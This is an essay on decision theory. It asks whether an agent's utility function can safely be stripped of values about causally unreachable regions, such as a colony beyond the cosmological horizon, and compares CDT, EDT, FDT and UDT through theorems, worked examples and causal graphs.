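# Logical correlation and the value of regions an agent cannot causally affect

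## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Most of its problems concern things the agent values and can affect. An agent may also value things it cannot affect, and it is not obvious whether valuing them can make any difference to how it should act.

Suppose that an agent cares about the people of a distant colony. The expansion of the universe has carried the colony past the agent's cosmological horizon, the distance beyond which no signal sent now will ever arrive. The agent and the colonists cannot causally affect each other. The agent's designer proposes to delete this value, reasoning that the agent is spending effort on a place its actions cannot affect and would presumably behave the same without the concern.

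Now suppose the colony's ruler is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program and, today, receiving the same inputs. If the agent decides to save grain, so does the ruler. No signal passes between them, so the designer's premise still holds. But it is harder for the agent to assume that what happens in the colony doesn't depend on its decision, because the ruler's decision comes from the same calculation the agent is doing.

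### The vocabulary

A utility function gives each complete outcome a number, with larger numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is complete when it covers everything the agent cares about, so the number can depend on the colonists as well as on things nearby. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) treats two outcomes as the same only if the agent is indifferent between them. A world where the colony thrives and an otherwise identical world where it starves are two outcomes for the original agent, but a single outcome for the agent after the designer's edit.

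The reachable region is the part of the world that the agent's actions can causally affect, and the unreachable region is the rest. An unreachable region can be nearby, such as a sealed room next door, and the past is also unreachable in this sense. Causal decision theorists have long drawn a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes how Brian Skyrms separated the factors that an act may influence from those it may not. It also describes David Lewis's "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies fully which of the things the agent cares about its present acts would causally influence, and how.

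A distinction between outcomes is causally idle when its probability is the same under a causal intervention on any available action. If the colony has a 70% chance of thriving whether an intervention makes the agent save grain or spend it, then the difference between a thriving and a starving colony is causally idle for that choice. Causal pruning means removing such distinctions from the utility function.

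An agent's decision function is the mathematical function from inputs to choices that the agent computes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as a collection of rules and methods that takes a set of beliefs and goals and selects an action. A policy assigns a choice to every input the agent might receive, including inputs it never gets. A copy is another system that computes the same decision function, and it need not share a history with the agent. For example, two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both display 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares note that calculators on different sides of the universe would still agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. The ruler of the colony is related to the agent much as one of those calculators is related to the other.

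### Four theories and one dilemma

Whether the copy gives the agent a reason to keep caring about the colony depends on the agent's theory of choice. A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows how these theories differ. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent and its copy are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, and the dollars stand for utility.

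Followers of all four theories maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(A = a), x) · U(o)

The sum runs over outcomes o, and x is what the agent has observed. The operator do(A = a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the action to a, recomputes whatever the action causally affects and leaves everything else unchanged. The action does not causally affect the copy's move, so the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000p, and defecting is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever p is,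 so the agent defects. The copy defects for the same reason, and each leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT accept this result. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating here is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the intervention with ordinary conditioning. The agent chooses the action on which expected utility, conditional on taking it, is highest:

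EU(a) = Σ P(o | A = a, x) · U(o)

Given that the agent cooperates, the copy almost certainly cooperates too, so cooperating is worth about 1,000,000 and defecting about 1,000. The agent cooperates. The trouble with EDT is that it counts every correlation, including those that have nothing to do with anybody's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer 1,000,000. On the standard reading an EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, although refraining does not make it any healthier. (Some evidential theorists have refined versions that smoke.)

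Functional decision theory (FDT) goes back to interventions but moves them to a different place. The agent chooses the output of its decision function that is best when everything depending on that function varies with it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

Suppose the decision function F outputs "cooperate" on input x. Then both the agent and its copy cooperate, because both compute F. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000 and defecting 1,000, so the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two choices "subjunctive dependence", though they concede that nobody yet knows how to derive its structure from observation and experiment. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not compute F, so an FDT agent smokes. FDT is also contested at a more basic level. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* attributes the disagreement to different standards of assessment: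 Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, while the orthodox view allows that a rational choice can leave people reliably poorer.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the older of the two proposals. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X and returns an output. Any program that calls S with that input gets the output, and the output also determines what happens in any program that calls something logically equivalent to S. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. Since the agent may not know which program it lives in, Dai defines the utility function over the execution histories of many programs at once.

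In later versions the agent chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where M(f, E) serves as the probability of history E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best f before it looks at any input, and then returns whatever f assigns to the input it receives. In the dilemma, a policy of cooperating has both players cooperate, so a UDT agent cooperates.

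The move to whole policies fixed a fault in choosing each action separately. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that sees the result of a coin flip and then picks $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, picks a different amount. If the agent chooses its answer to each result separately, it may expect the simulation to pick $10, which makes $10 its own best choice. Choosing both answers together avoids this problem, and the agent gets $20.

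FDT and UDT overlap heavily. Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version also ranges over policies. The two theories differ mostly in how they treat dependence. FDT uses Pearl-style interventions on a logical variable, while, according to LessWrong, Dai favours something closer to conditioning.

### Logical dependence and ignoring one's observations

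UDT combines two separable features, logical dependence and updatelessness, and each gives its own reason to hesitate before pruning. Logical dependence means that the agent counts what its choice implies for other systems that compute the same function. Updatelessness means that it evaluates policies from a prior standpoint, without first dropping the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that in ordinary problems an updateless agent picks the same policy as one that updates first and then chooses. The policies can differ when somebody's behaviour depends on what the agent would do on evidence it has not received.

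MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that the two features are independent by working out every combination. They count FDT as updateless and define it by an intervention on the agent's whole decision rule, with no conditioning on observations. Besides the dilemma against a copy, they use a problem with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the second box full. An agent that updates on seeing the second box full takes both, since the million is there either way. The predictor foresees this, so such agents usually find the second box empty, and the paper puts their expected winnings at about $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing the second box full can expect $990,010.

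| Theory | Updates on observations first? | Against a copy | Two full transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Defects | Takes both |
| Updateless CDT | No | Defects | Leaves the $1,000 |
| EDT | Yes | Cooperates | Takes both |
| Updateless EDT | No | Cooperates | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Updateful FDT | Yes | Cooperates | Takes both |
| FDT | No | Cooperates | Leaves the $1,000 |

Updateless CDT leaves the $1,000 but defects against its copy in the other room. It chooses its policy from the prior standpoint, and that policy causally affects what the predictor does but not what the copy does. Updateful FDT does the opposite in both cases, taking the $1,000 and cooperating with the copy.

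In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy's move changes the agent's own winnings, but the ruler of the colony can change nothing that the agent will ever receive. The ruler's choices affect the agent's expected utility only because the agent's utility function covers the colony, and the designer wants to delete that part of the function. Logical dependence may give an FDT agent a reason to choose as it would like the ruler to choose, but only if the agent still values the colony.

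Updatelessness matters in a different situation, which doesn't require a copy beyond the horizon. Suppose an old image reaches the agent and shows that the colony burned down before it crossed the horizon. An agent that updates gives no further weight to worlds in which the colony survived, so its preferences about how the survivors fare seem safe to discard. An updateless agent still chooses its policy for the input "image of a burned colony" from a standpoint at which the colony might have survived. If somebody in the surviving branch treats the colonists well or badly based on a prediction of what the agent would do on seeing that image, the colonists' welfare is relevant to the choice of policy. The best-known case of this kind is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent pays up after losing a coin toss because a predictor would have rewarded it for that disposition had it won. How much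 weight such branches get depends on how far back the prior standpoint lies, which the essay *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* leaves open in its definition of updatelessness.

### Two claims about pruning

The designer's proposal conflates two claims. The equivalence claim is that, in every decision problem the agent might face, exactly the same options maximise expected utility under the causally pruned utility function as under the original. This mathematical claim is true or false only relative to a decision theory, since the same pair of utility functions can yield the same choices under CDT and different ones under FDT. It also depends on whose utility function is pruned. Yudkowsky and Soares include goals among the inputs to a decision function, so pruning the agent's utility function but not the ruler's may also change the relation between the two.

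Under a rule in Dai's original post, an algorithm that receives input X can safely ignore a program that never calls it with X and is also logically independent of its output. This rule resembles the designer's causal pruning but is narrower in two ways. First, it requires logical independence, whereas causal pruning requires only causal independence. Second, it lets the agent skip a program in one calculation without removing it from the utility function, so the program can count again when a different input arrives.

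The obligation claim is a normative claim that a rational agent must keep the values that pruning would remove. The formulas above do not settle it, because each takes U as given. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the philosopher James Joyce's view that decision theories disagree about the standpoint from which to assess an action, not about what is valuable. Someone could therefore grant that pruning changes an FDT agent's choices and still deny the obligation, arguing that the edited agent wants something else and pursues it competently. Someone could also accept the equivalence claim and argue for keeping the idle values anyway, in case the agent is wrong about what it can influence.

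## Why a causal decision maker can usually discard unreachable value

The designer's proposal is safe for an agent that follows CDT and has separable utility, meaning utility that is the sum of one term for the reachable region and one for the unreachable region. Write r for what happens in the reachable region and d for what happens in the distant one. Then

U(r, d) = u(r) + v(d)

An agent with this utility function can care enormously about the colony, but what happens there doesn't change how much the agent values a good harvest at home.

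### The baseline theorem

Suppose that utility is separable and that no available action changes the distribution of the distant region under intervention, so that P(d | do(A = a)) = P(d) for every action a. Then deleting v does not change how the agent ranks its actions.

The proof starts from CDT's formula, leaving out the observations x, which stay the same throughout:

EU(a) = Σ P(r, d | do(A = a)) · [u(r) + v(d)]

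The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the formula splits in two:

EU(a) = Σ P(r | do(A = a)) · u(r) + Σ P(d | do(A = a)) · v(d)

By assumption, the probabilities in the second sum are the same for every action. The second sum is therefore a constant, K:

EU(a) = Σ P(r | do(A = a)) · u(r) + K

Adding K to every action's score cannot change which score is highest, so an agent that uses u alone chooses as before.

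Suppose that spending the grain has a local value of 3 and saving it a local value of 5, while the colony is worth 40 either way. The original agent compares 43 with 45, and the edited agent compares 3 with 5. Both save the grain, since saving is better by 2 units in each case. The 40 can be an expected value, such as an even chance of 0 or 80. Only differences in utility affect a choice in expected utility theory, and ratios have no meaning, so it doesn't matter that saving looks about 5% better before the edit and 67% better after it.

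The proof holds even if the two regions aren't independent of each other. A blight might threaten both harvests, so that a poor harvest at home is evidence of a poor one in the colony. The sum still splits into a part for each region, and the colony's part is still the same for every action.

Skyrms's version of CDT gives the same result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for it, the probabilities of the factors outside the agent's influence do not depend on the action. A term of the utility function that depends only on those factors therefore adds the same amount to every action's score.

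Ethicists use a similar shortcut. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) discusses a principle called Sum of Differences, which compares two outcomes by adding up the differences in value at each place or person. Anyone the choice doesn't affect contributes zero and drops out of the comparison. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that this holds on most proposals even when the unaffected part of the universe is infinite.

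The theorem depends on CDT through its assumption about P(d | do(A = a)). In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) study how populations that a choice cannot affect should influence that choice. They assume CDT, which guarantees that the agent can treat causally inaccessible populations as a fixed background. They leave open how to identify the background under other decision theories.

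### When the distant region changes what local outcomes are worth

Without separability the theorem fails, even for a causal decision maker and even if the distant region is fixed. For example, an agent might want to maximize the average welfare of everyone in the world. Ten people live nearby at welfare 5, and 980 people live beyond the horizon at welfare 8. The agent can create ten more people nearby at welfare 6, but it cannot affect the 980.

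| Option | Local average | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 50 / 10 = 5 | 7,890 / 990 ≈ 7.97 |
| Create ten people at 6 | 110 / 20 = 5.5 | 7,950 / 1,000 = 7.95 |

The original agent creates nobody, because new people at welfare 6 would lower the world average. If the designer edits its utility function to cover only local people, the agent creates them, because they raise the local average. The agent cannot affect the distant people's welfare, but that welfare determines whether adding a life at welfare 6 counts as an improvement.

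In the published version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) give a general account of such cases. They call a theory of value separable if adding the same unaffected population to two alternatives never changes which is better. The total view is separable, but the average view is not. They also prove that as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to rank local options the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level. In this case, that level is the average welfare of the unaffected population.

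In the example c is 8. Creating nobody leaves ten people who are each 3 below the level, for a score of −30. Creating the newcomers adds ten people who are each 2 below it, which lowers the score to −50. Creating nobody is therefore also better on the critical-level theory. The agent would prefer to create nobody even if the unaffected population were far smaller than 980. The bound in Tarsney and Thomas's theorem is five people here. With exactly five distant people at welfare 8 the agent is indifferent, and with six it prefers to create nobody.

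Real unaffected populations may be very large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. They ask how much average welfare the present generation should give up, per unit of probability, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume that the present generation has welfare 1, the future people would have welfare 2, and the unaffected background population averages 0. If the initial chance of catastrophe is even, an average utilitarian's answer is about 2 with no background population, about 4,000 with one of 10¹³, and about 20 million with one of 10²⁰. The welfare figures are only illustrative, but an average utilitarian who ignored past populations could be wrong about this trade-off by a factor of millions.

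Diminishing returns cause the same problem. On variable value views, each extra life adds less value the more lives there already are, and Tarsney and Thomas show that these views converge on the same critical-level ranking as the average view.

The problem also arises for an agent with diminishing returns to total welfare, but only when it faces risk. Suppose that utility is the square root of total welfare. When the agent knows the outcome of each option, a fixed distant population cannot change the ranking, because a larger total always has a larger square root. Now suppose it must choose between a certain local total of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If it ignores the distant region, the certain option is worth 2 and the gamble about 1.58, so it chooses the certain option. If the distant total is 100, the certain option is worth √104 ≈ 10.20 and the gamble is worth the average of √100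 and √110, or about 10.24, so it should gamble. To ignore the distant region under risk, the agent therefore needs a utility function that is a sum of local and distant terms, as in the theorem, and not just one that passes Tarsney and Thomas's test for known outcomes.

### Averaging over the distant region

A causal decision maker with non-separable utility can still stop tracking the distant region if it first works out what the region contributes on average. Suppose that the distant region is independent both of the agent's action and of what happens locally, so that

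P(r, d | do(A = a)) = P(r | do(A = a)) · P(d)

For each local outcome r, average the original utility over everything that might be happening in the distant region:

u*(r) = Σ P(d) · U(r, d)

The sum runs over the distant possibilities only. Substituting into CDT's formula gives

EU(a) = Σ P(r | do(A = a)) · u*(r)

The new function assigns a number to each local outcome, regardless of the distant outcome. Every action has the same expected utility as before, so the ranking of actions is unchanged. In the welfare example, u* assigns 7.97 to creating nobody and 7.95 to creating ten people, and the agent correctly declines to create them. The designer's original edit went wrong because it treated the distant region as empty instead of replacing it with its expected contribution.

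Unlike the baseline theorem, this repair requires the local outcome to be independent of the distant one. Suppose the colony has already planted a new strain of grain, which is equally likely to thrive or fail there. The agent can plant the same strain, which will succeed at home exactly when it succeeds in the colony, or an old strain whose success depends on a local coin flip. Each harvest yields 100 or nothing, and utility is again the square root of the total. With the old strain, the two harvests are independent and expected utility is about 8.54. With the new strain, both succeed or both fail and expected utility is about 7.07, so the agent should plant the old strain. But both options offer an even chance of 100 or nothing at home, so any utility function that depends only on the local harvest gives them equal expected utility. No such function can reproduce the agent's preference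 for the old strain, even though the agent has no causal influence on the colony.

Even where the repair works, the agent has to redo it whenever its beliefs about the distant region change, because u* contains the probabilities P(d) as well as the agent's values. In the earlier choice about creating ten people, suppose that the 980 distant people are equally likely to have welfare 8 or 2. If they are at 2, creating the newcomers raises the world average from about 2.03 to 2.07. Averaged over both possibilities, u* is 5.00 for creating nobody and 5.01 for creating ten people, so the agent should create them. Then an old signal from the region arrives and shows that the distant people are at 8. The agent still cannot affect them, but it should now create nobody. An agent that had deleted U and kept only the old u* would still create the ten people, and could not calculate the correction. An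 agent could therefore use u* for everyday choices, but it would need to keep U.

Recomputing u* has its own drawback, because it lets others manipulate the agent. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with two galaxies that can communicate but not otherwise interact. Everybody in the Milky Way wants to maximise average welfare, and everybody in Andromeda wants to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send proof that they have done so. The critical level for people in the Milky Way falls to about zero, and they begin to act like total utilitarians, as the Andromedans wanted. An agent with a frozen u* would be immune to this manipulation, but it would be acting on a false picture of the world it cares about. Tarsney and Thomas don't regard the vulnerability as a strong reason to reject such values, since nearly every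 agent can be exploited in some way.

### The Egyptology objection

Many philosophers think that a sensible utility function would not create this problem. On the average view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians were very well off, a happy child may lower the average for all of history. Most people find this absurd, and ethicists call it the "Egyptology" objection. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit in 1984. They argue that any non-separable view is open to some version of it.

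Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to keep the attractions of averaging without making the value of a new birth depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The number of future people doesn't seem important to Grill, or to many others, as long as there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. He proposes averaging welfare within each period and adding up the averages, so that a child born today counts only toward the average for today's births.

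Tarsney and colleagues reply that this merely replaces unreachable ancestors with unreachable contemporaries. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the Egyptians across the Atlantic, whom she could not reach or know about. People today would have to consider aliens in galaxies too distant to contact within a lifetime. For regions that far apart, there is also no objective fact about which births are simultaneous, because under special relativity the answer depends on the observer's motion.

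Their most damaging criticism is that Grill's view can favour a change that makes everybody worse off. Suppose that two people born in the first period have welfare 10 and 6, and one person born in the second has welfare 2. The averages are 8 and 2, which sum to 10. If the person at 6 is instead born in the second period, and everybody's welfare is 1 lower, the averages become 9 and 3, which sum to 12.

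Still, Tarsney and colleagues do not claim that every non-separable view is absurd. Somebody might object to inequality only when it is between people in a morally significant relationship, such as members of the same political community. On that view, it could be wrong to create a person who would be much worse off than their neighbours, even if the choice doesn't affect the neighbours. Whether or not one agrees, the neighbours' welfare is at least plausibly relevant. The agent might have such a relationship with the colony if it founded the colony or shares a government with it.

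The average view has had a few defenders, including the economist John Harsanyi. They could try to stop the welfare of ancient Egyptians from affecting their decisions by keeping their theory of value but deciding as if it applied only to people in their causal future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a causal domain restriction, and it amounts to pruning an average utility function. Tarsney and Thomas think that somebody with non-separable values should instead accept that their decisions depend on distant lives. A central appeal of such theories is that they tell people to make the world better from an impartial point of view, and it is hard to see why improving one's own causal future should count in favour of an act that makes the world as a whole worse. The restriction may also achieve little. Even within one's causal future, most choices don't change the number of people and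 animals at each welfare level, and these populations are large enough to affect decisions in much the same way.

This seems right as an account of what the average view requires, though it doesn't make the view more attractive. The Egyptology objection is a reason to adopt separable values, and under CDT an agent that adopted them could discard all unreachable value. But the objection gives an agent that still cares about the world average no reason to leave unreachable value out of its calculations.

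The restriction can also set agents with identical values against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, A and B each maximise average welfare within their own causal future. A chooses first, creating either one person at welfare 0, who will die before B's turn, or one person at −1, who will still be alive then. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If A picks the person at 0, B ignores that person and creates the single person at 6, which leaves an average of 3 from A's standpoint. If A picks the person at −1, B creates the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average is 3.5. A therefore creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for A and 5 for B. They would have reached that outcome if B had counted the person who was already dead.

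## How a choice can be logically tied to an unreachable region

A causal decision maker can drop a separable concern for the colony because intervening on its action does not change the colony's prospects. An agent that follows FDT instead supposes that its decision function returned a different answer, then works out what else would change. Whether the designer can safely delete the colony from this agent's utility function depends on whether those changes include the colony's prospects.

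### Subjunctive dependence

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the change spreads along subjunctive dependence, of which causal dependence is a special case. In their example, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the result had been different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

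Yudkowsky and Soares treat the dependence as weaker but still present when occasional errors are possible. For example, a cosmic ray might corrupt one of two calculators that are adding the same numbers, so a person who reads the first display can't be certain of the second. The first is still excellent evidence about the second.

One defense of the distinction between predictors and mere correlates appeals to what a CDT agent would agree to in advance. Before the predictor in the two-box problem made its prediction, the agent would bind itself to leave the $1,000, since that would cause the predictor to fill the other box. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since that would not affect whether it has the lesion. So even a CDT agent has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

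This argument helps less with the colony. If somebody copied the ruler from the agent, the ruler would have inherited a commitment that the agent made before the copying. But if the ruler's program arose independently, nothing the agent did could have influenced it. The case for a tie then rests entirely on the claim that the two compute the same function.

### A test using graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. MacDermott and colleagues add a layer of variables for mechanisms, the rules that determine how each ordinary variable responds to the others. An agent's choice is an ordinary variable, and its decision rule is that variable's mechanism. They draw two such graphs for the prisoner's dilemma between twins, and both also apply to the colony.

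The physical graph starts from the source code that the agent and the ruler both run. One chain of arrows leads from the code to the agent's decision rule, then to its choice, then to the granary at home. Another leads from the code to the ruler's decision rule, then to the ruler's choice, then to the colony's welfare, which storms over the colony also affect. In this graph, changing the agent's rule means changing the compiled program in the agent's own machine, so no path leads from the agent's rule or choice to the colony.

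The logical-causal graph adds an arrow from the agent's rule to the ruler's rule. In this graph, changing the agent's rule means changing what the code does wherever it runs. The new arrow creates a path from the agent's rule through the ruler's rule and the ruler's choice to the colony's welfare. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could draw the influence in both directions, but they point the arrow away from the agent because the graph represents the world from the deciding agent's point of view.

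A variable is idle for CDT if the physical graph has no directed path from the action to that variable. It is idle for FDT if the logical-causal graph has no directed path from the decision rule to it.

The proof is short. The joint probability of all the variables in such a graph is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Intervening on the action A removes A's own factor and puts the chosen value a into the factors of A's children. Let N be the set of variables that no path from A reaches. Every parent of a variable in N is also in N, since otherwise a path from A would reach that variable. The factors for N therefore never mention a. Summing over all the other variables leaves

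P(n | do(A = a)) = Π P(v | parents of v)

where the product runs over the variables in N. The right-hand side is the same for every a. A CDT agent also conditions on its observations, but these precede the action and so belong to N themselves, and the result stands.

The same steps apply to FDT, with the decision rule in place of A and the logical-causal graph in place of the physical one. The agent doesn't condition on its observations here, because the graph may contain a path from its decision rule to them. In the FDT version of the baseline theorem, if utility is separable, a term that depends only on variables the decision rule cannot reach adds the same amount to every option, so deleting it doesn't change how the options rank.

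Suppose the colony has a 90% chance of thriving if the ruler saves grain and a 40% chance if the ruler spends it, and the agent thinks it 60% likely that the ruler will save. A CDT agent then puts the colony's chance at 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% whichever action it considers, so the colony's welfare doesn't affect its choice. An FDT agent puts the chance at 90% on the supposition that its function returns "save" and 40% on the supposition that it returns "spend", so the colony's welfare can change what it chooses.

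FDT still permits a good deal of pruning. If the agent's dislike of storms over the colony is a separate term in its utility function, the designer can delete that term, because neither graph has a path to the storms. The agent should keep its beliefs about storms, though, since it needs them to predict how the colony will fare.

A variable with no path is always idle, but a variable with a path can be idle too, because influences along two paths might cancel. A shift in the colony's chances may also be too small to change the decision, which depends on what is at stake in each region.

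### Where conditioning and intervening disagree

An EDT agent doesn't need the arrows in either graph. It treats a variable as idle if the variable is statistically independent of its action, given what it has observed. By this definition the colony is not idle, even in the physical graph, because the shared source code correlates the two choices. So FDT and EDT agree about the ruler.

EDT and FDT disagree about things that don't compute anything. For example, the smoking lesion problem can be adapted to a distant colony. Suppose the agent's processor and the colony's water pumps contain chips from the same production run, which has a 50% chance of being flawed. The agent saves grain 80% of the time if its processor is flawed and 40% of the time if it is sound. The pumps fail exactly when the chips are flawed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the pumps fail is 67% given that the agent saves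 and 25% given that it spends. An EDT agent that cares about the colony's water therefore has some reason to spend its grain. For an FDT agent, the chance is 50% either way, because the pumps do not depend on its decision function.

| Variable | CDT | FDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granary at home | Not idle | Not idle | Not idle |
| Colony's welfare, through the ruler's choice | Idle | Not idle | Not idle |
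| Storms over the colony | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| Failure of the colony's pumps | Idle | Idle | Not idle |

An EDT agent might escape the conclusion about the pumps. If it can detect its own inclination to save, that inclination is already evidence about the chips, and the choice adds none. According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, so it is probably an adequate substitute. That may be too quick, because the two approaches can also disagree in the opposite direction, with FDT ignoring a reasoner whom EDT counts.

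### What Dai's agent may ignore

Wei Dai's rule about which programs an algorithm S can ignore on input X amounts to a similar test, though he drew no graphs. If a program never calls S with X and is logically independent of S's output on X, then no path leads from that output to the program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the algorithm leaves such a program out of the calculation because no choice it could make would affect the program. It doesn't have to declare the program impossible and rescale the remaining probabilities.

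Logical dependence, as Dai describes it, doesn't require full equivalence. A program might call an algorithm that agrees with S only on some inputs, or one that returns only the first bit of S's answer, so a tie may cover only one aspect of a choice. Suppose the agent decides whether to save and how much, while the ruler has a simpler program that always agrees with the agent on whether to save but sets the amount by a fixed table. The colony then depends on whether the agent saves, but not on how much. Or suppose the two programs agree only after poor harvests. After a good harvest, the agent can leave the colony out of its calculation, but it should keep the colony in its values because the next harvest may be poor.

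Dai's rule is about consequences, so it doesn't remove the problem of non-separable utility. The agent that wanted to maximise average welfare could ignore the 980 distant people when working out what its choice affects, but not when judging which effects are good.

The same reasoning limits how the agent can use its own observations. Suppose the agent learns of a blight at home, and the ruler doesn't. If the agent uses this news in the calculation they share, their inputs differ, and the agent can't assume that the ruler will reach the same answer. The agent can still use the news safely if it relies only on shared knowledge for the part of the choice that the colony depends on, such as whether to keep a reserve for bad years, and uses its private knowledge for the rest, such as which silo to use. If the blight bears on whether to keep a reserve at all, the agent can't separate the two parts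 this way, and has to consider its policy for both inputs, with the news and without it. News that reaches both of them doesn't cause this problem. If a star midway between the agent and the colony exploded in view of both, the agent and the ruler could take it into account and still have the same input.

### Copies, approximations and similar reasoners

Exact sameness is a demanding standard. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal definition, the agent intervenes on a variable for the output of FDT given one particular world model, dependency graph and history of observations. If one ruler has read one more weather report than another, their histories differ, so strictly speaking, different variables represent their choices. The theory's implications therefore depend heavily on how it handles reasoners who are nearly but not exactly alike.

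Errors that occur after the shared calculation are easy to handle, and they weaken the tie in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose the ruler computes the agent's own function but does the opposite of its answer 1% of the time. The FDT agent then puts the colony's chance of thriving at 89.5% if its function returns "save" and 40.5% if it returns "spend", instead of 90% and 40%.

Real agents have limited computing power, so they can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably approximate it differently. SMK (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that each approximation then needs its own node in the graph, with the ideal theory as an ancestor of both. An agent that intervenes on its own approximation cuts the arrow from the ideal theory. Supposing a different answer for itself then doesn't change the other agent's answer, so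 it defects. An agent that conditions on its answer leaves the arrow in place. Its own cooperation is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other agent will do, so it cooperates.

In the colony example, suppose the ideal theory is equally likely to favour saving or spending, and the agent and the ruler each match it 99% of the time, with independent errors. Their choices then agree about 98% of the time. An agent that conditions puts the colony's chance of thriving at about 89% given "save" and 41% given "spend", but an agent that intervenes puts it at 65% either way. The correlation is almost as strong as it was with the 1% slip, but for the intervening agent the colony is now idle, and the designer can delete it if utility is separable.

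One reply is that the other agent might happen to use exactly the same approximation. SMK thinks this is too unlikely to matter, because the number of possible approximations is vast and probably infinite. But how likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, if the two approximations are identical with probability q and otherwise independent, cooperating is better by 1,000,000q − 1,000, which is positive whenever q is above one in a thousand.

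Or the two agents might work out the ideal answer to easy problems and approximate only the hard ones. They would then share a node for the easy ones, but SMK replies that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place. That requirement seems too strict. SMK's nodes stand for a theory's answers to a whole class of problems, while Yudkowsky and Soares's variable stands for the output on one input. If both agents find the ideal answer to the problem in front of them, it isn't obvious why a difference over some other problem should break the link between their choices. SMK considers dividing the problems one by one, but doubts that real agents describe their situations in enough detail, or in the same terms, for that to work.

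Charlie Steiner, commenting on SMK's post, rejects the premise that the nodes are fixed in advance. He regards a logical node as a practical device for predicting what happens when one decides, and different agents may draw their nodes differently. On his view, an agent could restore the tie by drawing a single node for "what reasoning of this kind concludes". But then the agent's choice of model determines which distant people count, and we still need an account of what makes one model better than another.

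This difficulty is smaller for predictors. A system that models the agent tracks the agent's own approximation, including its errors, so it is downstream of the node on which the agent intervenes. A distant region that contains a simulation of the agent is therefore harder to prune than one that contains an independent reasoner of equal ability.

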